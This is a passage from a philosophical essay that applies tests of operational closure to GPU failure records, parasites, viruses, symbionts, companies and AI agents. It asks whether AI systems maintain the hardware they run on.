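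The Llama 3 record provides a rough check on the 5 per cent. Meta attributes 58.7 per cent of the 419 unexpected interruptions to GPU problems. That is 246 in 54 days, equivalent to about 10 per cent of the GPUs a year. (Meta's itemised counts add up to 268, which would give 11 per cent.) The table applies this rate and IBM's to the same 10,000 accelerators.

| Failure rate | Failures a year, with prompt replacement | Average time between failures | Still working after five years without replacement |
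|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent a year, as an illustration | 500 | 17.5 hours | 7,800 |
| 10 per cent a year, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 6,100 |
| 2 per cent a month, IBM's lower figure | 2,400 | 3.7 hours | 3,000 |
| 5 per cent a month, IBM's upper figure | 6,000 | 1.5 hours | 500 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the sourced rates. Many of Meta's interruptions may have needed only a restart, and IBM's figure may refer to whole servers, which have many more parts that can fail than a single chip.

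Neither assumption holds exactly. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, and Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines. When a few bad machines cause many of the problems, removing them leaves a more reliable fleet than the formula predicts. As the fleet ages, wear makes it less reliable than predicted. A broken pump can also stop a whole row of servers at once.

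A failure rate measured on one cluster is also a poor guide to the rate on another. *TrainMover* cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs. If the rate per GPU were the same everywhere, a job on 16,000 would fail about every half hour, but the Llama 3 job averaged 2.7 hours between failures.

An agent needs far fewer chips than a training run. If its model runs on eight accelerators that fail at 5 per cent a year, the chance of losing one or more in six weeks is between 4 and 5 per cent. The agent that looked after a company's software for six weeks was very unlucky that its model server lost two processors. For most such agents, a map of what would stop without what might contain no arrow from the technicians if it covered six weeks, but it would contain one if it covered 20 years.

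### Two years without a technician

When a chip fails, operators can replace it or accept the lost performance, according to *Oobleck* (2025), a proposal for accelerators that keep working when part of them breaks.

Microsoft ran a whole site on the second option. In spring 2018 it lowered a sealed steel tube with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, 117 feet down, and left it there for two years. Microsoft says it filled the tube with dry nitrogen, and that the few servers that failed early would go offline. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports a failure rate one-eighth that of a comparison group on land.

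The researchers suspected that the difference arose because nitrogen corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and because nobody was inside to knock one component while replacing another. If they were right about the second reason, some of the upkeep on land repairs damage done during earlier upkeep.

Eight failures among 864 servers in two years is a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the formula gives a site a half-life of roughly 150 years, but this estimate is unreliable because two years is too short to show how servers wear out. The design avoided piecemeal repairs by having people rebuild everything at intervals, and Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a site about every five years. The servers were ordinary cloud machines from 2018, and today's densely packed AI accelerators may not last as well. Microsoft has since ended the project, according to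 Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success*.

The trial comes close to the removal test for closure. Microsoft removed on-site repair but kept the supplies, which were electricity from the Orkney grid and cooling from the sea. About 99 per cent of the servers were still working at the end, so repair did not enable the site's computing over the two years. Failure logs record similar but unplanned removals. When a GPU breaks and a job stops, the log entry is evidence for an arrow from the GPU to the job.

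These arrows all point towards the computation. For a closed set to include the hardware, an arrow would also have to run from the computation back to the machines. Finding one would mean stopping the computation and waiting to see whether repairs or deliveries of parts stopped too, which none of these operators did. If a model's earnings pay for the technicians who maintain its hardware, the arrow runs through the company's accounts and would not appear in a hardware log.

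## Checking the test on viruses and parasites

Like software in a data centre, parasites and viruses depend on equipment that something else maintains, and biologists have studied their inner workings in detail. Nearly all biologists count single-celled parasites as organisms, but they have argued about viruses for about a century. A sensible test of closure should therefore find a closed network in the parasites and at least help explain why viruses are hard to classify.

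### Parasites that import their energy

Cells carry energy in a small molecule called ATP. Using that energy turns ATP into ADP, which most cells turn back into ATP with energy from food. Some parasites take ATP from their host instead.

Microsporidia, single-celled relatives of fungi that infect animals from honeybees to humans, grow and divide only inside a host cell and survive outside it as thick-walled spores. According to *Transporter gene acquisition and innovation in the evolution of Microsporidia intracellular parasites*, they have only about 2,000 to 3,000 protein-coding genes, and every species has lost the mitochondrial pathways for making ATP. Some species can still get energy by breaking down sugar, though they seem to do so mainly as spores. *Enterocytozoon bieneusi*, which infects people, has lost that ability too and cannot make any ATP. *Microsporidia*, a short review, adds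 that the group has lost many of the genes for making amino acids, membrane lipids and nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

The parasite imports ATP through transporter proteins in its own outer membrane. An observer could list four processes: the host's production of ATP, the parasite's import of it, the parasite's protein synthesis, and the upkeep of the parasite's membrane. Removing each in turn gives the following results.

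1. Without the host's ATP, all three of the parasite's processes stop.
2. Without the import, protein-making and membrane upkeep run out of energy.
3. Without protein-making, nothing replaces worn-out transporters or the proteins that look after the membrane, so import and membrane upkeep fail.
4. Without the membrane, the transporters have nothing to sit in, and the ribosomes (the molecular machines that assemble proteins) drift off into the host cell.

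Nothing the parasite does keeps the host's ATP production going, so that process is not part of a loop with the other three. Those three enable one another and are precarious. If we removed everything in the parasite except its transporters and kept the host healthy, the transporters would still break down, and the host has no genes for replacing them.

Microsporidia also pass the stricter test. A ribosome steers the joining of amino acids and is unchanged by it, so it is a constraint, and the parasite's ribosomes make the proteins that go into new ribosomes. The host supplies materials, but the parasite uses them to maintain itself. An amino acid from the host doesn't act as a constraint until the parasite's ribosomes build it into a protein. Lipids are the least clear case, because they arrive nearly ready for use and form membranes with little help. Microsporidia would fail the test if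 the host delivered finished transporters and ribosomes.

Experimenters have also tested how much *Chlamydia*, a genus of bacteria with a similar way of life, depends on its host. Its cells alternate between an infectious form that travels between host cells and a replicating form that divides inside them. *Biphasic Metabolism and Host Interaction of a Chlamydial Symbiont* reports that in *Protochlamydia*, a relative that lives in amoebae, the gene for the ATP transporter is among the most active 1 per cent of genes. The transporter swaps one ADP from the bacterium for one ATP from the host, so it brings in energy but no extra material. In *Enlightening Energy Parasitism by Analysis of an ATP/ADP Transporter from Chlamydiae*, Trentmann, Horn and colleagues (2007) purified this protein and placed it in artificial lipid bubbles, where it still imported ATP quickly.

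*Chlamydia trachomatis development requires both host glycolysis and oxidative phosphorylation* describes an experiment in which researchers infected human cells and, twelve hours later, added a drug that blocks one of the cells' two main ways of making ATP. The number of new infectious bacteria fell by 90 to 95 per cent, and a drug that targets the other pathway had the same effect. Yet the first drug lowered the cells' ATP by only about 20 per cent and the second by about 50 per cent. Lack of ATP therefore cannot fully explain the fall, and the bacteria may also have run short of another molecule that they import through the same kind of transporter. Either way, the experiment supports an arrow from the host to the parasite.

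*Quantitative Proteomics of the Infectious and Replicative Forms of Chlamydia trachomatis* describes a 2012 experiment in which Omsland and colleagues kept both forms of the bacterium outside host cells and fed them. Both forms made new proteins and some ATP. Making proteins is not the same as reproducing, so the experiment does not show that a host provides only supplies. It does show that *Chlamydia*, when given nutrients, can make the proteins that do its work, whereas a server on a bench computes when given power but makes none of its own parts.

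### What a virus contributes to an infection

Outside a cell, a virus is a particle, or virion, made of DNA or RNA inside a protein shell and sometimes a lipid envelope. Most virions do nothing, so an observer would have no processes to list. They persist because they are stable, much as a weights file does. A few are less inert. Koonin, Dolja and colleagues write in *Viruses Defined by the Position of the Virosphere within the Replicator Space* (2021) that the particles of pandoraviruses, giant viruses that infect amoebae, can maintain an electrical and chemical gradient across their membranes.

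*Viruses in Biology* (López-García and Moreira, 2012) describes what happens when a virion meets a cell. The viral genome enters, and the cell's machinery reads it and uses the cell's energy to make the proteins it encodes. These usually include a polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA or RNA. The polymerase uses materials from the cell to copy the genome. Shell proteins assemble themselves around the copies, and in many infections the cell then bursts and releases the new virions.

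Maturana and Varela's definition gives a clear reason to exclude viruses. During an infection the host's ribosomes make the virus's components, and the shell that might count as a boundary encloses the genome only when the virus is inactive. Some viruses that infect bacteria build a compartment inside the cell in which they copy their genome, but the host's ribosomes make the proteins for that too. López-García and Moreira trace the dispute to two old views of what comes first in life, self-maintenance and self-replication. Anyone who puts self-maintenance first has to exclude viruses, since they have no metabolism of their own. *The social life of viruses* recounts a similar point by the virologist Luis Villarreal, that most definitions of life involve self-replication and autopoiesis, and viruses lack both.

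The test of enabling relations is less decisive. Tobacco mosaic virus has an RNA genome of about 6,000 letters that encodes four proteins, one of which contains a polymerase. Suppose an observer follows two processes in an infected leaf cell, copying the viral RNA and making the polymerase. If the copying stops, the existing viral RNA eventually breaks down, and the ribosomes can no longer make polymerase from it. If polymerase production stops, the existing enzymes wear out and the copying stops, so each process enables the other. Both are fragile because their molecules break down, and no one could remove that fragility by deleting an instruction. The loop even seems to pass the test for constraints, because the RNA guides the ribosome, the polymerase guides the copying, and neither is used up in a single round.

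Read literally, the definition implies that some viruses form a small closed network while they are inside a cell, but other infectious agents do not. A viroid is a short strand of RNA that encodes no proteins, and the host's enzymes copy it, so only one process would be on the list. Satellite tobacco necrosis virus encodes a shell protein but no polymerase, so it relies on another virus to copy it. Koonin and colleagues describe a range from replicators that carry little more than a signal for the host's enzymes to large viruses with an almost complete copying apparatus.

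This result is awkward for a theorist who wants closure to pick out organisms, but it is easier to accept once we ask which constraints each loop renews. In a microsporidian, the closed set includes the ribosomes, the membrane and most of the proteins that do the parasite's work. In tobacco mosaic virus, it includes the RNA and the polymerase, but the ribosomes that build the polymerase belong to the plant. The plant builds from the virus's design and does the upkeep. The agent that stops when it loses its notes is in the same position, because its loop does nothing to maintain the machinery it runs on.

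### The infected cell as the living virus

In *The Origin, Nature and Definition of Viruses (and Life)*, Patrick Forterre argues that biologists have mistakenly judged viruses by their virions. He compares counting virions to estimate the number of viruses to counting fish eggs to estimate the number of fish. In his view, the organism appears during infection. When certain viruses infect a bacterium, they often destroy its chromosome, leaving viral DNA as the only DNA in the cell, and redirect its metabolism towards making virions. Forterre calls the infected cell a virocell. If the host's genome keeps working alongside the virus, the cell is a ribovirocell, which contains two organisms.

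Treating the infected cell, or virocell, as the living form of the virus answers the objection that viruses have no metabolism, because a virocell has one. This view also fits evidence that infection changes what a cell can do. According to *Viral infection in the ocean*, many viruses carry metabolic genes that are active during infection, and infected cells can produce new kinds of lipid that the virus needs.

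Whether a virocell is operationally closed depends on the period considered. For the first few hours, its metabolism and membrane sustain each other, as they did before the infection. But the genes for ribosomes are lost with the bacterial chromosome, and Koonin and colleagues know of no virus that encodes a working ribosome. The virocell therefore relies on the ribosomes it inherited, much as Microsoft's sealed tube of servers off Orkney ran for two years on what people had installed. A virocell usually bursts long before its ribosomes wear out, so its inability to replace them rarely matters. Over a period long enough for them to need replacing, the virocell would not be closed, because its genome could not produce new ones.

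In a ribovirocell, the host goes on renewing its ribosomes. The cell as a whole is closed, but this is no evidence that the virus is part of the loop, because the cell was closed before the virus arrived. If the virus's activity stopped and the cell carried on, the virus would be outside the loop, like an AI process on a cluster that would keep running without it. Viruses of photosynthetic bacteria often carry genes for the machinery that captures light, and these can enhance the host's photosynthesis. But the genes give an enabling arrow from the virus to the cell only if the cell would stop without the viral versions.

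Forterre doubts that autonomy can separate living things from nonliving ones, because parasites and symbionts lose it gradually and no single gene marks the transition. He concludes by counting as living any biological individual that takes part in the process of life, which can include a single protein. This definition may suit his purpose, but it is too broad to help decide whether a network maintains itself.

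In *Are viruses alive?*, the evolutionary biologist Eugene Koonin and his co-author Starokadomskyy (2016) argue that the question is "effectively without substance", because the answer depends on a definition of life that is bound to be arbitrary. When Salon (2022) asked Koonin for a definition, he proposed one that required both a genome and a metabolic network, and noted that it excluded viruses. The two positions are compatible, because the second only states what follows from one definition.

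His more useful distinction is between reproducers and replicators. A cell is a reproducer because it divides and each daughter inherits working membranes, ribosomes and enzymes. Viruses are replicators because copying the genome is typically enough, and they rely on reproducers for energy and most of their materials. The distinction also applies to software. An operator who copies a weights file to another data centre copies a pattern, and another organisation has to provide the working machinery there.

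*Eukaryogenesis* compares two microbes to show how strained the ordinary vocabulary can be. The bacterium *Rickettsia bellii* and the giant Mimivirus can both replicate in the same amoeba. They have DNA genomes of similar size, and each has its own enzymes for copying DNA and transcribing it into RNA. Yet biologists call the bacterium alive and have no good word for the virus. Under the closure test, the difference between them is physical: the bacterium builds its own ribosomes and the virus does not. Some relatives of Mimivirus encode nearly everything else needed to make proteins. If biologists found one that also built its ribosomes, it would be much closer to the bacterium under this test, whatever they called it. Whether an organism converts its own energy would not settle the matter, because microsporidia convert almost none and are still closed.

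### Computer viruses and other software

A computer virus is a program that writes copies of itself into other programs or files. Like a biological virus, it contains instructions for copying itself and relies on its host to carry them out. If copying with inherited changes were enough for life, a computer virus whose code varied a little with each copy would count as alive, though hardly anyone would call it that.

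Computer viruses differ from biological ones in the machinery that copies them. Tobacco mosaic virus causes the plant to build a new physical structure, the polymerase, which then copies the virus. A computer virus changes the contents of existing memory and storage, and the processor that copies it would have been there anyway. The code also doesn't need constant recopying, because a virus file that never spreads again stays on the disk as long as the disk works, whereas viral RNA inside a cell breaks down.

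Some malicious programs do form a loop, running as two processes that monitor each other. When a user closes one, the other restarts it. Each needs the other only while someone keeps closing them, so the dependence comes from the user's attempts to remove them.

The table sets these cases beside the six-week agent.

| | Microsporidian | Tobacco mosaic virus | Computer virus | Six-week agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
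| Who makes its working parts? | The parasite, from materials the host supplies | The plant's ribosomes, following the viral RNA | Programmers write the code, and factories make the chips | Developers write the program, factories make the chips, and the agent writes its notes |
| Who converts the energy? | Mostly the host | The plant | The power station and the computer's power supply | The power station and the data centre's power equipment |
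| Who copies it? | The parasite, by dividing | The viral polymerase, which the plant built | The computer, following the virus's code | The operator's software, if anyone wants a copy |
| What remains when the host stops? | Spores | Virions | A file on the disk | The weights file and the notes |

The entries in the bottom row look similar, which is a reason not to judge closure by what survives in storage. A spore contains ribosomes and a membrane that can resume functioning in a new host, whereas a virion or a file contains a pattern that other machinery has to use.

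### Language models that write their own genome

NASA defines life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. People disagree about whether viruses are alive, partly because viruses evolve but, as *Viruses in astrobiology* explains, do not use outside matter and energy to build internal order as cells do. Language models could also come to evolve without sustaining themselves. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze (2026) tested whether they can meet the Darwinian half of the definition.

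He drops the word "chemical" and considers the objection that a language model cannot be self-sustaining because it relies on machines and code it did not make. He answers that no organism makes everything it needs. Humans need a mate to reproduce and must eat the amino acids their bodies cannot make. A virus needs a host's building blocks, metabolism and copying machinery. Self-replicating programs need an interpreter, the program that carries out their instructions. If such needs disqualified language models, he argues, they would disqualify every known form of life.

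In his main experiments the inherited material, which he calls the genome, is a piece of text. The simplest version is 1,791 characters of Python code. A coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it, along with the rest of the software. An enclosing program, "the box", takes each generation through the same steps:

1. The box runs the text as a program. The program writes a second program, a trainer.
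2. The box runs the trainer, which builds a small new language model and trains it on the same text until the model has more or less memorised it.
3. The box gives the new model a fixed prompt and samples its reply one character at a time.
4. The reply becomes the genome of the next generation.

The text therefore serves both as instructions for building the offspring and as the content that the offspring learns to repeat. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed the same double use for self-reproducing machines, and genes work this way too. Mutations occur when the box samples the wrong next character, which happens occasionally because the model gives every possible character some probability.

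Training builds the model's weights from scratch in each generation, and the box prevents any program from reading its parent's files, so only the text can carry anything forward. The box also supplies the Python interpreter, the computing time and the sampling. It never edits a genome or chooses what an offspring will be like, whereas in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm an outside program does the copying and mutating.

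The first genome replicated for three generations. Of the 20 offspring sampled from each model, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every mutation in the rest was fatal, as expected when nearly every character is code. Hintze then added about 1,000 characters of comments, which the computer copies but never runs. In one descendant, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error.

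To test selection, he started with a deliberately poor copier and gave each of 100 models the same budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training used up part of the budget, and each offspring cost 1 trillion of what remained. With B for the budget, C for the cost of training and R for the cost of an offspring, the number of offspring is

(B − C) / R, rounded down.

The starting model took 15.6 trillion operations to train, so it left 24 offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, mostly because of two mutations that changed the model's size and how it trained. In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents by speed of replication alone. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out.

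These results support his claim about Darwinian replication for tiny models, but he found the method much harder to apply to larger ones. He had a small pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters teach an untrained model with the same architecture. After about two days on a data-centre GPU, the new model reproduced the genome almost perfectly but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests.

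His answer to the objection about self-sufficiency is right, since outside dependence does not rule out closure either, but his examples are of very different kinds. Amino acids are supplies, and a mate is necessary for having children, not for staying alive. Only the virus relies on others for the machinery itself, as a language model does, and biologists dispute whether viruses are alive. An argument that assumes they are cannot persuade someone who excludes them because they don't maintain themselves.

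He also compares the box to the physics and chemistry around a cell when describing the experiment, but to the machinery of a host cell in his conclusions. Either comparison works for replication, but the difference matters a great deal for closure, because a cell has to keep renewing its ribosomes, while the laws of chemistry need no repairs. The box is closer to the host cell because it runs on chips that wear out, and technicians replace them while the models do none of the upkeep.

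The replication cycle looks like the loop in tobacco mosaic virus. Training produces a model that emits the text, and the text directs the next round of training. But a trained model does not decay as viral RNA does. Nothing in the chemistry of a disk would stop the box from sampling the same model a million times, or from training a million models on one saved text. Each generation needs the one before it, but once a model exists, it can produce text without further training. Models are replaced only because a rule in the experiment moves the box on to their offspring.

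Closure and Darwinian evolution can each occur without the other. A mule keeps itself alive for decades but usually leaves no descendants. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model's weights were its genome, and the model emitted a program that copied them with small random changes. Twelve populations independently disabled the line of code that made the changes. They then replicated perfectly and stopped evolving, but they depended on the machine they ran on as much as before.

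Hintze ultimately defends self-replication together with evolution, which he takes to be what the Darwinian definition asks for. In any case, selection in the box could not have produced models that helped keep the chips running, because the models had no network access, could not start other processes and could write only to their own folders. Even if a mutation had helped, it would have brought no advantage, because every model received the same budget.

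## Checking the test on obligate symbionts and organelles

Microsporidia take energy and materials from their hosts but build their own working parts. Some bacteria that live inside insect cells became more dependent, as did the bacteria that evolved into mitochondria, the compartments where most complex cells make their ATP. Over many millions of years, these lineages lost the genes for one working part after another and began to receive finished parts from outside.

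An obligate symbiont is a partner that cannot live without its host, and an endosymbiont is one that lives inside the host's cells. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024), most biologists call an endosymbiont an organelle once the host makes proteins for it and moves them in across its membranes. The ancestor of mitochondria was a free-living bacterium, which would pass any test of closure, but a mitochondrion today gets nearly every part from the cell around it. Partners at intermediate stages should show how closure changes as a symbiont becomes an organelle.

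### Which parts each partner still makes

The bacterium *Buchnera* lives in aphids and makes the amino acids that are lacking in their diet of plant sap. Its genome runs from 412,000 to 671,000 letters, depending on the aphid, according to *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers*. *The frontier between cell and organelle* (Tamames, Gil and colleagues, 2007) describes a strain with 422,000 letters and 362 protein-coding genes that still has complete machinery for copying its DNA, transcribing it and making proteins. Like a microsporidian, then, it turns supplies into its own ribosomes and polymerases, but unlike a microsporidian's host, the aphid also needs *Buchnera*.

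*Carsonella* lives in psyllids, another group of sap-feeding insects. The strain that Tamames and colleagues analysed has a genome of 159,662 letters with 182 predicted genes. They compared these with a list of genes that any cell should need. Several enzymes for copying DNA were missing, as were 15 of 50 essential ribosomal proteins and at least nine of the enzymes that attach amino acids to the small RNAs that carry them to the ribosome (some of these genes were present but too damaged to work). They concluded that this strain was no longer a living organism but something between a cell and an organelle.

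That conclusion rests on DNA sequences, because nobody can grow these bacteria in the laboratory. Tamames and colleagues also doubted that the strain could feed its host, since it had lost the pathways for three essential amino acids. *Carsonella* from a different psyllid has amino acid pathways, and *Complete genome of the mutualistic symbiont “Candidatus Carsonella ruddii”* treats them as support for its nutritional role, so the doubt may apply only to the strain Tamames and colleagues studied.

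The smallest bacterial genomes outside organelles belong to *Vidania*, which lives in planthoppers. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 50,141 letters and 68 identified protein-coding genes, and another with 52,460 letters and 62. The two insects' lineages separated about 263 million years ago. Each genome shrank independently to about a third of its ancestor's size, yet the two kept almost the same genes. Both have genes for ribosomal RNA, 35 or 38 ribosomal proteins, some polymerase subunits and the pathway for one amino acid, phenylalanine. Neither has any genes for the amino-acid-loading enzymes. A ribosome cannot make proteins without these enzymes, so they presumably come ready-made from the insect.

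We don't know how the missing proteins would get into the symbionts. Tamames and colleagues suggested that *Carsonella* uses proteins that the insect makes for its own mitochondria. Michalik and colleagues saw unusually many mitochondria in the cells that house one of the tiniest *Vidania*, and no obvious source of the missing proteins among neighbouring bacteria. This is consistent with the suggestion but does not show that it is right.

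Genome size is a poor guide to dependence, as shown by *Sukunaarchaeum*, an archaeon (a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria). Harada, Nishimura and colleagues, in *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core*, found its genome of 238,000 letters among the DNA associated with a marine alga. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), more than half of the genome is genes for replication, and the organism has its own simplified ribosomes but almost no recognisable genes for metabolism. The microbiologist Tim Williams told the magazine that it had gone in the opposite direction from *Carsonella*, which kept genes for making nutrients and lost much of its ability to reproduce. If that is right, *Sukunaarchaeum* is an extreme energy parasite that still builds its own machinery. But nobody has seen the organism or identified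 its host, and many of its genes match nothing in the databases, so there is a slim chance that some are metabolic genes that have changed beyond recognition.

The nitroplast is the opposite case, with a large genome but heavy dependence on its host. It lives in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* and converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. Its genome has about 1.4 million letters, nearly 30 times as many as the smallest *Vidania* genome. Sørensen and colleagues still count it as an organelle because it imports hundreds of proteins that the alga makes. It also divides in step with the alga.

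Researchers directly tested which proteins each partner makes in a second recent organelle, the chromatophore of the amoeba *Paulinella*. They gave the amoebae a radioactive label that marks new proteins, along with a drug that blocks either the chromatophore's ribosomes or the host's. The host's ribosomes made two small proteins of the light-capturing apparatus. These proteins enter the chromatophore and join proteins made there, so the working apparatus contains parts from both partners.

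Mitochondria depend most on their host cell. No mitochondrial genome encodes more than 66 proteins. The human one, about 16,600 letters long, encodes 13, all of them parts of the apparatus for making ATP. The cell makes every protein in the human mitochondrion's ribosomes and the channels through which those proteins enter.

| Partner | Genome | Constraints it still makes | Constraints it gets from others |
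|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera*, small strain | 422,000 letters, 362 protein-coding genes | Ribosomes, polymerases and most enzymes for amino acids | Few known |
| *Carsonella*, 2007 strain | 159,662 letters, 182 predicted genes | Most ribosomal proteins and the core of its polymerases | Several enzymes for copying DNA and loading amino acids (inferred) |
| *Vidania*, smallest strain | 50,141 letters, 68 identified protein-coding genes | Many ribosomal proteins, some polymerase subunits and the enzymes for one amino acid | All the amino-acid-loading enzymes and probably much of its envelope (inferred) |
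| *Sukunaarchaeum* | 238,000 letters | Ribosomes and machinery for copying and transcribing DNA | Unknown, though it must obtain materials from a host |
| Nitroplast | About 1.4 million letters | Many of its own proteins | Hundreds of proteins from the alga |
| Human mitochondrion | About 16,600 letters, 13 protein-coding genes | Parts of the apparatus for making ATP | Nearly everything else, including all its ribosomal proteins |

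Sørensen and colleagues distinguish metabolic from genetic integration, and their distinction closely matches the one between supplies and upkeep. A metabolically integrated symbiont receives only small molecules, and in theory it could live outside the host if someone supplied the right ones. A genetically integrated symbiont receives proteins that replace those it can no longer make, so nutrients alone would not be enough for it to live outside the host.

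### Closure by degrees

The series could be read as showing that closure comes in degrees, with a lot in *Buchnera*, less in *Carsonella* and almost none in a mitochondrion. The natural measure would be the share of a partner's constraints that its own constraints help to renew. For essential ribosomal proteins, this share is at most 35 out of 50 (70 per cent) in *Carsonella* and zero in the human mitochondrion. *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* similarly describes endosymbiosis as a continuum from loose associations to genetic integration.

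The measure is informative but easy to misread. A bacterium that makes 19 of the 20 kinds of amino-acid-loading enzyme has 95 per cent of the set but still cannot make most proteins, because almost all of them need the missing amino acid. Losing one enzyme is therefore enough to end its independence, and losing the other 19 changes little more. The total also depends on what the observer counts, since the chromatophore's light-capturing apparatus could count as its own, the host's, or half of each.

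By definition, a set of constraints is either closed or not, and even a small set can qualify. *Vidania*'s polymerase makes the RNA for its ribosomes, and its ribosomes make the subunits of its polymerase, so each depends on the other. Both also need enzymes from outside, which the definition allows. So *Vidania* still has a closed set, though it is only a small core compared with *Buchnera*'s.

Operational closure does seem to disappear in human mitochondria. Biologists keep lines of yeast and human cells whose mitochondria have lost all their DNA. These mitochondria cannot make any proteins, yet they persist and keep importing proteins from the cell, provided the growth medium supplies a few things the cell can no longer make. So a human mitochondrion does not need to make the 13 proteins encoded in its DNA to persist, whatever they do for the cell. Maturana and Varela's stricter criterion,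 which includes making one's own boundary, fails much earlier in the loss of genes. According to Sørensen and colleagues, symbionts with genomes shorter than 200,000 letters have often lost the genes for all the main components of the bacterial envelope and must build it from the host's lipids.

### Closure of the whole

The other reading is that closure moves from the part to the whole. Testing this requires a map that includes both partners. The aphid's feeding enables *Buchnera*, and *Buchnera* makes amino acids that enable the aphid to grow and repair itself, so a path of arrows leads from each to the other. By the rule used earlier for batteries and cooling pumps, they belong to one system. This is already true at the first stage of the series, while *Buchnera* still has a closed network of its own. A microsporidian and its host never form one system, because no arrow runs from the parasite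 back to the host.

In some cicadas the symbiont *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages inside the same insect. Michalik and colleagues describe these as complementary, since each lacks genes that another retains, and they apparently exchange the products. A map of only one lineage would suggest that the cell should be dead, because its loops run through the other lineages and the insect.

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela held that an autopoietic system can become a component of a larger system, which may itself be autopoietic. In its role within the larger system, the component produces something other than itself, as a gland cell does when it makes a hormone, even if it also continues to produce itself. Moreno and Mossio treat multicellular organisms similarly, with closure both in each cell and in the organism that the cells compose. On this view, the two readings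 are compatible for *Buchnera* and conflict only when the part stops being closed, as the mitochondrion has.

The philosopher Leonardo Bich has proposed speaking of degrees of integration rather than degrees of closure. He asks how far the parts of a multicellular system control one another's activity. An animal's hormones and nerves coordinate distant organs, whereas a bacterial film's signals travel only a short way relative to its size, so the film is less integrated and arguably less of an individual. The same question applies to symbionts. The nitroplast divides when the alga does, a form of control that would not appear in a map of which parts stop working without which others.

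For AI, reading closure as a matter of degree gives a true but not very useful answer. The six-week agent renews its notes but not its hardware, so it might renew most of its constraints if we count files, but almost none if we measure by weight or cost. It is more helpful to list which constraints it renews, as the table does for the symbionts.

Under the reading by wholes, the question is instead whether an AI process takes part in a larger closed network. A part can do that without being closed itself, as every enzyme does.

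### A company as the closed whole

Suppose a company's only income comes from selling the use of one model. An observer follows four processes for five years: serving the model; collecting income from customers; paying for electricity, parts and wages; and repairing the machines. If the company stops serving the model, it has nothing to sell and loses its income. It can then no longer pay for repairs, and the machines fail one by one until the model can't run. Each process depends, directly or indirectly, on all the others, so the four form an operationally closed network that includes serving the model.

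The list rightly leaves out the technicians. They would find other work if the company closed, so they don't depend on it for their existence as people, but their repairs to these particular machines do depend on it. In this case, the company keeps itself going, but the program and its machines don't keep themselves going.

The loop could break if investors cover the company's losses, because the income then enables nothing, just as the agents in OpenLife lived on their allowance whatever they earned. It could also break if the company has another product. If the company replaced its model with a competitor's, the loop would stay intact, but with the competitor's model in it.

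Replaceability alone doesn't exclude a component, because symbionts are replaceable too. Michalik and colleagues found *Vidania* in 87 of the 149 planthopper species they sequenced, and in every species that lacked both *Vidania* and a second ancient bacterium, *Sulcia*, they found fungi instead. But those replacements happened over evolutionary time. A single planthopper cannot swap its symbionts, whereas a company can change models while its customers barely notice. An observer looking at five years should therefore list "serving some model" as the component and draw the arrow to the income from that entry. The particular model is a component only for as long as nothing else could do its job, which might be a few weeks. The six-week agent usually has no arrow to the company's survival, because most companies would just have messier software without it.

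What each side contributes matters for the stricter test. The AI process brings in money, which is a supply, and receives working parts in return. *Vidania* has a similar exchange with its insect host if the inference about the missing enzymes is right, since the bacterium supplies an amino acid and receives finished machinery. The company's technicians and purchasing rules direct the renewal of its machines, and the model's computation has no part in directing it. The chips come from factories that would keep running if this company failed.

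One could define the whole more broadly to include the factories. Manufacturers make AI accelerators because customers buy them, mostly to train and run models. Making accelerators, running models, selling the results and ordering more accelerators could then form a loop across an industry. The loop depends on sales covering the orders, and outside investment can hide a shortfall for years. No individual AI process would be a member, since the industry would survive the loss of any one of them.

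### Luhmann's social systems

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann took the idea of a closed social whole much further. In *Social Systems* (published in German in 1984), he borrowed the word autopoiesis and argued that societies and organisations consist of communications, which produce further communications. A communication, on his account, combines information, an act of uttering it and an understanding of it. It is over as soon as it happens, so the system lasts only while each communication leads to another. An organisation is a social system whose communications are decisions, each of which sets up the next. For Luhmann, people are outside the system, in its environment, though it needs them as an animal needs air.

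This seems to suit AI well, because whether a message counts as a communication depends on its place in the sequence, so a program's output might qualify. Elena Esposito, a sociologist in Luhmann's tradition, argues that algorithms can take part in communication without being intelligent. On this view, if a company's purchasing system orders a part and a supplier's system accepts, a network of decisions has continued itself, regardless of who or what wrote the messages.

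Maturana and Varela both resisted extending autopoiesis to societies. Maturana objected to a theory of society that left out human beings. Varela was willing to call institutions closed, but he thought that calling them autopoietic confused self-production with closure in general. A cell literally produces its molecules, but a decision does not produce the next decision in that sense, and a society does not produce a physical boundary for itself. Critics such as the management theorist John Mingers add that communications do not generate anything by themselves, because people do the communicating.

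The removal test supports Mingers. If everyone at a company left, its decisions would stop, whereas if its decisions stopped, the staff could meet and make new ones. People enable the decisions, and not the reverse. This is compatible with Luhmann's view that people are outside the social system, but hard to reconcile with his claim that communications keep themselves going. The company does contain a loop, but it runs through payments and repairs.

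Even if Luhmann is right, his theory would not settle the question about hardware. Ordering a new pump is a communication but fitting it is not, so his account places the machines, like the technicians, in the system's environment. The closed system he describes would contain an AI process's messages but none of the equipment that computes them.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

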